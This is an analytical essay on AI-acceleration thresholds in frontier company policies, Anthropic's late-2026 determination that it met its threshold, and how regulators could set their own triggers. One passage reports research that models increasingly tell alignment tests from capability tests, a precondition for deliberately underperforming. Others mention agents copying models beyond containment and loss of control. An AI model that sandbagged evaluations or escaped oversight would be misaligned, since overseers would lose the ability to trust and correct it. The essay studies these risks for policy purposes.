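Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, the company reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt further tests, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split the new threshold into two levels. An AI system would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth of effective compute.

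The 2025 policy quantified the higher level, two years of progress in one, as roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. This was based on Anthropic's estimate that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Against that baseline, the 81-fold growth in the current example would be an acceleration of only about 1.2 times. That example's ninefold baseline is only illustrative, but the comparison shows that "double" means little until a company has fixed its baseline.

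On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy that contained this threshold. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, so being able to do all of a junior researcher's work would not be enough for a model to cross a threshold.

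The rewrite also changed what Anthropic would do on reaching a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge. One executive had argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic makes a similar argument in the new policy, saying that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

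Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since the rewrite, in April and July. Under the July revision, a large contribution from AI doesn't count if overall progress hasn't sped up. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI kept it at the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold wouldn't be met, because the slowdown from other causes could go on cancelling out AI's contribution. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but a regulator who used the same rule could still miss how dependent a company had become on AI to do its research.

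### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This threshold measures help to researchers, so converting it to a pace of progress requires assumptions. If the assistant is worth as much as the researcher, research labour doubles and progress becomes about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as having reached "High".

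OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, and accepts either of two signs of this. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a whole generation of model improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. This is the only one of the three companies' current thresholds that requires a faster pace to last.

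OpenAI's factor is hard to compare with the others because it is measured against 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in the second half of that year, when it introduced reasoning models. Both o1 and o3 came from that period, so five times the pace between them could be about ten times OpenAI's pace before reasoning models.

An internal safety group at OpenAI reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At the High threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security against theft of the model. At the Critical threshold, it has committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is a firmer commitment than Anthropic now makes, but it would take effect at a much faster pace of progress.

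The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. A model meets the acceleration threshold if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (for example, twice as fast). It meets the automation threshold if it could do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The automation threshold is narrower than Anthropic's replacement route, which covers the entire research staff, but stricter about cost.

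Google's own governance bodies decide how to respond. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security for each threshold, higher for automation than for acceleration. It also calls for the company to make the case that the remaining risk is acceptable before deploying a model widely, including for large-scale internal use. The acceleration threshold applies only after a model has sped up progress, so on its own it would give late warning. Google DeepMind tries to correct for this with tests meant to alert it before a model reaches the threshold.

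In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, considers how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of AI in the development process call for stronger safeguards. An inspector might be able to check a configuration without estimating a baseline rate. But a threshold based on configuration doesn't show how fast a company is progressing, because two companies with the same set-up could be improving their models at very different speeds.

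### The thresholds side by side

The table expresses each threshold as an acceleration factor where its wording allows. Thresholds that describe what an AI system can do or how a company uses it can't be converted, because the system's effect on the pace of AI development also depends on compute, adoption and bottlenecks.

| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | Required duration | Acceleration factor |
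|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement route | Ability to do all research staff's work at up to five times the cost | Its current research staff | None | Conversion fails |
| Anthropic, acceleration route | Pace of overall capability progress | Expected rate without AI, and fastest extended rate without it | None | 2 |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025, since replaced) | Ability to automate entry-level research | An entry-level researcher | None | Conversion fails |
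| Anthropic, effective scaling (2025, since replaced) | Growth of effective compute | 2018–2024 average | One year, observed or projected | 2 |
| OpenAI, High | Help given to each researcher | Researchers in 2024 | None | About 1.2–1.3, if an assistant is worth one researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Ability to outperform research scientists | Human research scientists | None | Conversion fails |
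| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Time needed for a generation of improvement | 2024 | Several months | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | 2020–2024 | None | 2, as an example |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do an AI research team's work at similar cost | A team at Google | None | Conversion fails |
| IST | How a company uses AI in development | Routine AI development | Not applicable | Conversion fails |

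Thresholds that use the same factor can still differ if they apply it to different baselines. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 12 index points a year from 2020 to 2024, and 16 a year during their fastest extended stretch. Doubling the average gives 24 points a year, while doubling the fastest stretch gives 32. At 28 points a year, the company would meet a threshold written like Google DeepMind's but would not meet Anthropic's, which compares a company with its own past. If it had also gained 16 points in 2024, it would need 80 a year to reach OpenAI's factor of 5. A regulator that copied the word "double" from a company's policy would still have to decide which rate to double.

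All three companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The chief executive and that officer both approve each risk report, which must discuss whether the company has crossed the relevant thresholds. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

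### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic made its determination while preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its first prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Among the risks for investors, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article that compares the filings and credits a bot as co-author.

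Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to say that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic also added to its warning about late detection, admitting that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in time in the past.

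UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes more of the amendment. Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It also didn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control of that work.

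On 5 November, METR published its 1.9-times estimate and said the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, two variants of one model, on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

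The next day, Anthropic filed a second amendment, in which it set a price of $70 to $78 a share and said it had determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic removed the sentence about not having designated any current model but kept its statement that it was still assessing the data.

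### Why the two statements are compatible

The system card covers only Mythos 5.2, but the determination is about the pace of a series of models, including some that don't exist yet. Mythos 5.2 can therefore fall short of the threshold while Anthropic expects its successors to arrive fast enough to meet it.

Suppose a company's baseline is 15 index points a year, so the threshold is a pace of 30. Its models have gained 27 points over the past year, 1.8 times the baseline. Based on training runs under way, it forecasts a gain of 18 points over the next six months, a pace of 36 a year. The company has met the threshold on its forecast but not on its observed progress, and the policy allows it to use either.

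Including expectations is sensible, because scores lag behind research. But the determination is hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check. METR reported that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts of future models' results. Zinner also points out that the filing doesn't identify the models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. Without those details, outsiders can't later tell whether the forecast was right.

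Anthropic's reason for making the determination on 10 November is also unclear. The wording changed from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days, and the filing gives no new measurement to explain the change. New forecasts could have prompted it, or Anthropic may have reconsidered how its policy applied to evidence it already had. Companies selling shares also have a legal reason to disclose important risks fully, so lawyers may have influenced the timing. The determination may still be right, but it is weaker evidence of a sudden change in November than the dates alone suggest.

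### What followed from the determination

Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, but the policy lists measures the company plans to take at this level. It plans to carry out ambitious security research projects and keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to improve its internal testing until this finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do. It will publish its findings in risk reports with external review.

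Anthropic recommends a more demanding standard for the industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong case that its models won't help even state-backed users cause a catastrophe, that malicious insiders can't misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic has committed to delaying development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can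 already make that argument, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches their protections. Anthropic accepts that it will often have too little information to tell whether either situation applies. Clear evidence of a long lead would have been hard to find, for example, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't define them.

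Anthropic's determination exposed a gap in its external review requirement. The policy requires a full review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected progress, which it could do without naming any such model. On a strict reading, the requirement therefore won't apply until Anthropic concludes that a future model crosses the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review, and METR reviewed the August report before Anthropic had made any determination.

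Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. According to ETV Bharat, the report that Sam McCandlish had promised a few days earlier would also cover new safety and security measures and where the company stood against its policy. Two days after the determination, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company's next public filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 17 November with the same price range. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027.

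Anthropic may also change the threshold before then. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a new version of the policy, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new wording by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give earlier notice or get outside approval.

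## Setting a regulator's thresholds

The point at which a regulator's rules stop keeping up with AI depends partly on how fast the regulator can act. Progress that is too fast for a two-year rulemaking process may be manageable for an agency that can respond in six months. A regulator that copies a threshold of "twice as fast" from a company's policy therefore has no particular reason to expect it to be suitable. It can work out a better threshold from its own lead time and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

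### From lead time to a threshold

Suppose a regulator takes 3 months to detect a change, 9 to decide on a response and 12 to put it into force, or 24 months in total. At 15 points a year on Epoch's ECI, models gain 30 points in that time, about the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A rule designed for GPT-4 would first apply to models like Opus 4.6. If progress were twice as fast, models would gain 60 points, and the regulator would have to finish all three steps in 12 months to keep the gain to 30.

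The same calculation works for other values:

change during the lead time = baseline rate × acceleration factor × lead time

If a regulator can accept at most 30 points, it can tolerate an acceleration factor of 1 with a lead time of 24 months, 2 with 12 months, and 4 with 6 months. The regulator in the example therefore cannot tolerate any acceleration.

A regulator has to judge how much change is acceptable, but past experience can inform that judgement. Models took fifteen months to saturate CORE-Bench, which is a gain of about 19 points at 15 points a year. A regulator relying on that test would therefore have needed a new one well before models had gained 30 points. A duty to report incidents should last much longer, because it depends less on what models can do. A regulator could reasonably set a different tolerance for each kind of rule.

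### If the pace keeps rising

A pace that keeps rising is harder to handle than one that doubles and then stays constant. If the pace starts at 30 points a year and rises by half each year, models gain about 92 points over 24 months. To keep the change in each cycle to 30 points, the regulator needs a cycle of about 10 months at first, 7 months a year later and 5 months the year after that.

Few institutions could keep shortening their cycle like this, so the regulator also has to start earlier. A regulator with a 12-month lead time can wait until progress reaches twice the baseline rate if the pace will then hold steady. If the pace is rising by half each year, the regulator has to act at about 1.6 times the baseline, because the pace will pass twice the baseline before the response takes effect. Cotra considers compounding acceleration a reasonable default expectation, which favors using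 the lower figure.

Detection may also take longer as progress speeds up. METR (2026) expected that by late 2027 there might be so many new models, needing so many new tests, that it would struggle to keep even itself informed without AI's help. Three of its researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI systems with time horizons of about 200 hours, to learn how they would work with them. A regulator with fewer specialists than METR would presumably struggle to keep up sooner.

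### Lead times of real laws

The assumed times for deciding and implementing seem realistic, judging by New York's RAISE Act. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025, the governor signed it about nine months later, in December, and it takes effect about twelve months after that, on 1 January 2027. The assumed three months for detection looks much too optimistic, since METR published its finding about Anthropic thirteen months after the change in pace.

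The EU's rules for standalone high-risk systems are a slower example. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it became law in August 2024, and companies have to comply with these rules from December 2027. The table adds METR's detection time to both laws' timelines.

| Timetable | Detect | Decide | Implement | Total | Change at 15 points a year | Change at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
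| Assumed | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months | 30 points | 60 points |
| New York's RAISE Act | 13 months | 9 months | 12 months | 34 months | 43 points | 85 points |
| EU high-risk duties | 13 months | 39 months | 40 months | 92 months | 115 points | 230 points |

The AI Act covers far more than research automation, so a narrower EU law could move faster. But even under New York's timetable, there would be more than 30 points of change at the baseline rate. A better threshold can't solve this problem, because the regulator would be too slow even if progress never accelerated.

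The regulator can do much of the slow work beforehand. Chan and colleagues argue in their paper on intelligence explosions that normal policymaking would be too slow, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Suppose a legislature has already passed the necessary powers, and the regulator needs one month to decide to use them and two to apply them. If detection takes three months, the lead time is six months and the regulator can cope with progress at up to four times the baseline rate. If detection takes thirteen months, the lead time is sixteen months and the limit falls to 1.5 times. In that case, faster access to companies' records would help more than speeding up the legal process any further.

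### Weighing a missed acceleration against a false alarm

A regulator will rarely be sure that progress has passed a threshold. If it acts and is wrong, it imposes costs for nothing. If it waits and is wrong, its rules fall behind. Let p be the probability that the acceleration is real. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

p × cost of a missed acceleration > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing an acceleration would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability of acceleration is above 10%. The threshold rises to 25% if a miss would do three times as much harm, and to 50% if the two would be equally harmful. Waiting for proof makes sense only if a false alarm would do far more harm than a missed acceleration.

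The Indian Express reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat this factor as lognormal (its natural logarithm follows a bell curve), the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the logarithmic scale. A factor of 2 is about a third of a standard deviation above 1.9, so the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is roughly 37%. If missing a real speedup is nine times as harmful as acting on a false alarm, that chance is easily high enough to justify acting.

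This reading treats a confidence interval as showing how likely different speed-up factors are, which is reasonable only for someone who had no strong view beforehand. A regulator who had expected a speed-up of 1.2 times should arrive at a lower probability. The reading also puts the middle of the distribution at 1.9, although the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.05. Using that midpoint raises the probability to 56%. Finally, the reading includes only the errors that METR's interval covers, and so omits errors from the choice of models and other decisions in the analysis.

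The probability is about the pace of progress, whatever its cause. Rules become outdated just as quickly if hiring, rather than AI, speeds up progress, but a regulator needs to know the cause to predict whether the pace will keep rising.

### What forecasters expected from a threefold acceleration

The cost ratio depends on what a missed acceleration would lead to, and forecasters disagree about this even more than about the pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight "experts", who had experience in forecasting AI or in technical AI research, and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

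Forecasters in the study predicted whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a year of the earlier progress would take four months. To compare two models, forecasters had to imagine how much more compute developers would need to match the newer model using the algorithms available when the older one came out. The developers would have about three months to adapt those algorithms. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value.

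This definition was demanding. At Anthropic's earlier estimate of 35-fold growth a year for roughly the same period, meeting it would take six years' worth of growth, or nearly two-billion-fold, in two years. The definition also suits a forecasting question better than a regulator's threshold. If the baseline is 15 points a year, a regulator that waited for a complete two-year period would let models gain about 90 points before responding.

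The experts gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. METR also asked for their forecasts if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, and the medians were then much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. Neither group thought that scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, since many already expected this by 2027. Month-long projects are therefore a useful signpost for a regulator whose advisers disagree, because the two groups roughly agreed in advance on what that result would mean.

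The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates considerably when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such large effects.

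A gap of that size matters more to the decision than the uncertainty about Anthropic's pace. Suppose a regulator who shares the experts' view considers missing an acceleration nine times as harmful as acting unnecessarily. If the harm from missing one is proportional to the risk of these events, a colleague who shares the superforecasters' view would rate that harm at least 36 times lower, which makes it at most a quarter of the harm from acting unnecessarily. The first would act at a probability of 10%, and the second only at a probability of at least 80%. In practice the gap between their thresholds should be smaller, because outdated rules also cause ordinary harms that both would count. The survey was very small, its experts weren't representative of the field, and on some questions participants differed by several orders of magnitude.

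### Watch, prepare, switch

The probability at which a regulator should act also depends on the downsides of the action. Drafting emergency rules has few downsides, so a regulator should do it on weak evidence. Putting the rules into force could delay useful products, so it needs stronger evidence. A three-step scheme can allow for this difference. The values below are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set its own.

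| Step | What the regulator does | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Collects the same figures from every leading developer each quarter | Immediately |
| Prepare | Gets powers, staff and draft rules ready | At least a 10% chance that a developer's acceleration factor exceeds 2, or two leading signposts past their values |
| Switch | Puts the prepared response into force | At least a 50% chance that the factor exceeds 2, or exceeds 1.6 if at least two leading signposts have risen over the past six months |

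The scheme combines the acceleration factor, a lagging signpost, with three leading ones. These reach their thresholds when AI leads half of a company's research work, when agents finish half of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and when AI matches human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. At the Switch step, the regulator uses the leading signposts to choose which acceleration factor to use. If they are still rising, the pace of progress probably is too, and the regulator should use the lower factor of 1.6. This assumes that the Prepare step has already cut the regulator's lead time to 12 months.

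A single reading is enough to trigger Prepare, but Switch requires two readings at least three months apart, because one unusually good model can create a false signal. At twice the baseline rate, models gain 7.5 points during a three-month wait, which is a quarter of the 30-point tolerance. Two year-long estimates taken three months apart also share nine months of data, so the second should include a separate figure for the new months.

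**Independent confirmation.** Switch also needs support from different data, analysed by different people. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this isn't independent confirmation because METR used Anthropic's records. A better candidate is the perplexity of OpenAI's pretrained models, which measures how badly they predict text. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how this improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing development. Perplexity would be hard to use alone because it misses gains made after pretraining, such as reasoning. Participants in METR's pilot study expected those gains to be the most likely to accelerate.

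**Missing data.** If a company doesn't report a leading signpost, the regulator treats that signpost as having passed its value for Prepare. Otherwise companies could avoid Prepare by not reporting. For Switch, where a mistake is more serious, an auditor gets the missing data from the company's records. If the company refuses access for two quarters, the regulator treats the acceleration as confirmed. Data redacted from a public report doesn't count as missing if the regulator can read the full version.

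**Reversal.** The regulator returns from Switch to Prepare after the estimated chance of exceeding the relevant factor is below 25% in four consecutive quarterly readings. Switch is harder to leave than to enter so that the rules don't change every time an estimate moves slightly.

Anthropic's latest delay shows why a regulator should require several readings before reversing a decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pretraining, which was due to start in November, by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security. If a year's progress arrives six weeks late, a measured factor of 1.9 falls to 1.7, even if research speeds up again immediately after. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. An auditor would have to confirm both dates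 before the regulator could decide how much of a lower reading was due to the delay.

### A trial run on the readings from late 2026

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so the trial run uses Anthropic's acceleration factor. The leading signposts come from different companies, a mix that a real scheme would avoid.

| Condition | Latest reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare: at least a 10% chance of a factor above 2 | 37% | Met |
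| Prepare: two leading signposts past their values | AI leads 26% of work at Anthropic; agents finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI; reviewers rejected both papers from week-long projects | Not met |
| Switch: leading signposts still rising | The first two rose during 2026 | Met, so the relevant factor is 1.6 |
| Switch: at least a 50% chance of a factor above 1.6 | 86%, using the same lognormal reading | Met |
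| Switch: two readings three months apart | One from an outside assessor | Not met |
| Switch: independent confirmation | Epoch's index of public models shows no comparable change | Not met |

The regulator would be at Prepare. A second outside estimate near 1.9 in February 2027 would satisfy the persistence rule, but the regulator would still need confirmation from other data.

Running the scheme also shows that its wording leaves unclear whether a company's own estimates count as readings. If they do, the estimate of 1.86 that Anthropic published in April means the persistence rule is already met, and only the lack of independent confirmation prevents a switch. The rule should probably count only estimates that an outsider has checked, since Anthropic's other figures during the year depended heavily on which models it included. A regulator would want to find such ambiguities in a trial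 run, before a company can dispute the rule's meaning.

METR's other calculations make confirmation harder to judge. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration isn't real.

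### Gaming, delay and false precision

Any company that expects a burdensome response when it reaches a threshold has a reason to stay below it. It could delay giving a new model to most of its staff until after a quarterly report, or reclassify some research as product work. It could also rely on weak evidence that suits it, such as the staff survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's February risk report.

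Models may also affect their own test results. In a November 2026 note for METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe how AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake. This doesn't show that models deliberately do badly on capability tests, but a model would have to recognise such a test before it could do so.

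Several signposts are harder to game than one, especially if they create opposite incentives. For example, a company that hides how much work its agents do will look less impressive to investors. The regulator should also control the definitions, because a company that can rewrite its own threshold, as Anthropic has done, doesn't need to game it. None of this would stop a company determined to falsify its records, so auditors need access to them.

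Late evidence is a more serious problem. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", Zinner reports, and the regulator would know even less. The low threshold for Prepare helps, though. With the same relative margin of error as METR's estimate, Anthropic's figure of 1.86 would have implied a 32% chance that the true figure exceeded 2, enough for the regulator to start preparing in April, seven months before METR's report. Some of those preparations would have been wasted if the jump at Claude Mythos Preview had turned out to be a one-off, but the rule allows for false alarms of that kind.

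Seven months might still not have been enough. At New York's pace, a law that legislators took up in April 2026 would have been ready for signature in January 2027. So governments that need new legislation shouldn't wait for any threshold to start drafting it. For them, the Prepare step is useful mainly for deciding when to add staff, run exercises and finish detailed rules.

A numerical threshold is falsely precise if a regulator treats 1.97 and 2 as meaningfully different. A probability such as 37% may also not show how much METR's estimate depends on choices in the analysis, so the regulator should check whether other plausible estimates would lead to the same decision.

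With the same relative margin of error, the estimate of 1.4 gives only about a 1% chance of a factor above 2, compared with 37% for the estimate of 1.9. A regulator who gives the two estimates equal weight gets 19%, which is still above the 10% needed for Prepare. It would stay at Watch only if it gave the lower estimate more than three-quarters of the weight. Switch is much more sensitive to the weighting. The chance of a factor above 1.6 is 20% on the lower estimate and 86% on the higher one, so equal weights give 53%, just above the threshold. The decision to prepare is therefore fairly robust to how the regulator weights the estimates, but the decision to switch depends on evidence it doesn't yet have.

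## Deciding what changes when a threshold is passed

A regulator needs to know which response it would want before it can prepare one. It could keep learning from experience but revise its rules faster, require companies to show that a model is safe before they train or use it, or slow AI development until its old methods of regulating work again. American politicians and AI companies proposed versions of all of these in autumn 2026. But by early December, there was no public sign that any government had adopted a law or regulation because of METR's or Anthropic's findings about acceleration.

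### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | What it protects against | What it costs | Legal power needed | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster revision | Rules that no longer fit current models | More specialist staff, and less stable rules for companies | Authority for an agency to amend rules without a new law | Easily, at the next revision |
| Duties written in advance | Delay after a company passes a threshold | Duties that may fit badly by the time they apply | A law that defines the threshold and names who decides | Yes, if the law says when the duties end |
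| Approval before training or internal use | Dangerous models that a company uses but doesn't sell | Delays to new models, and a risk of favouritism | Power to block work inside companies | A refusal can be, but harm from a wrongly approved model may not |
| Limits on autonomous research | A feedback loop too fast for people to follow | Slower research, perhaps including safety research | Power to inspect and restrict how companies use their own models | Quickly |
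| Slowdown or pause | Capabilities outrunning every kind of safeguard | Delayed benefits, and possibly a lost lead over rivals | Power over every leading developer, and probably agreements abroad | Legally yes, but a lost lead may be hard to regain |

Revising rules faster and slowing the technology down are both meant to preserve learn-as-we-go regulation. Requiring approval in advance largely replaces it, because officials have to decide before anyone has much experience with a model.

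Governments don't have to make the same choice for every use of AI. Rules for AI in hiring or lending could keep changing gradually while a few leading developers face stricter ones. Chan and colleagues think the strongest reporting and auditing duties make most sense for companies whose systems are at the frontier in their ability to do AI research, or above some meaningful level of that ability.

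### Faster rules and rules written in advance

If a legislature lets a regulator amend technical details without a new law, the regulator can revise its rules more often, but companies then have to plan for rules that may change every few months. Chan and colleagues suggest finding safe ways for officials to use AI in policy work. This could shorten analysis and drafting, but public consultations and court challenges might take as long as before.

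A regulator saves more time by settling the duties beforehand. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, sets out three priorities for policymakers: finding out how far companies have automated research, developing ways to steer and constrain an acceleration, and preparing society to adapt to one. Some of its proposals would suit a law that takes effect at a threshold. The law could require companies to run certain research agents on networks with no outside connection, so that an agent couldn't copy a model to another computer. Data centre operators could agree procedures with governments for pausing particular AI research jobs while other work continues. Governments could also prepare emergency plans for sudden job losses, international crises or a loss of control over AI systems.

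Such a law has to specify who decides whether a company has passed the threshold. If the company decides, it can delay the duties by delaying its decision. If an agency decides, it needs access to the company's records and may have to defend its finding in court. A long legal dispute over whether progress is 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast could use up the time saved by drafting the law in advance.

Dean Ball has a more basic objection. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he wrote in February 2026 that he didn't support safety and security standards for frontier models at that time, because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. He thought an attempt would probably make companies' practices worse, and he expected advanced AI to change which standards are feasible and which are desirable. His objection applies especially to duties written in advance, since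 officials have to write them when they know least.

Ball's argument doesn't depend on slow progress. In his most cautious scenario, automated research brings noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four. METR's November finding is therefore unsurprising on his view and doesn't refute it.

He would rather have companies disclose their plans and let private auditors check them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to document their safety practices, but he points out that neither provides a way to proactively verify that companies follow their own plans. He compares this to making companies publish accounts without auditors. By his rough estimate, financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, so a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay less than $50 million. AI audits might cost more at first,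 because AI has no equivalent of generally accepted accounting principles.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants more than transparency laws and similar steps. He wrote in June that they "are not enough", although for a long time little else had seemed possible. An auditor who checks a company against its own plan can report that the company broke it, but can't make the company adopt a better plan. Writing procedural duties in advance, such as admitting auditors or notifying the regulator of a new internal model, and leaving the technical standards until later would partly answer Ball. Procedures should go out of date more slowly than a list of required safeguards.

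Sarma and colleagues at RAND also propose policy options that perform well across a range of plausible development paths. Independent audits look good by that test because they help whether progress speeds up or levels off. Restricting what research agents can reach inside a company also looks good, given how much access they already have. A long pause does worse because it would require large sacrifices if progress were about to slow down anyway.

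### Approval before training or internal use

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five elements for federal AI legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

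*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. This would cover the period when a company's researchers have a new model but the public doesn't, which matters most if the model is speeding up research. He wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Chan and colleagues similarly worry that a government could use powers to slow research against every company except one it favours.

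Approval before training is harder to get right than approval before internal use, because there is no model to test yet. Officials have to rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities and on the developer's plans for containing it. If the forecast is too low, they will approve a more dangerous model than they intended. A law could therefore require a light review before training and a full one before staff start using the model.

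Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

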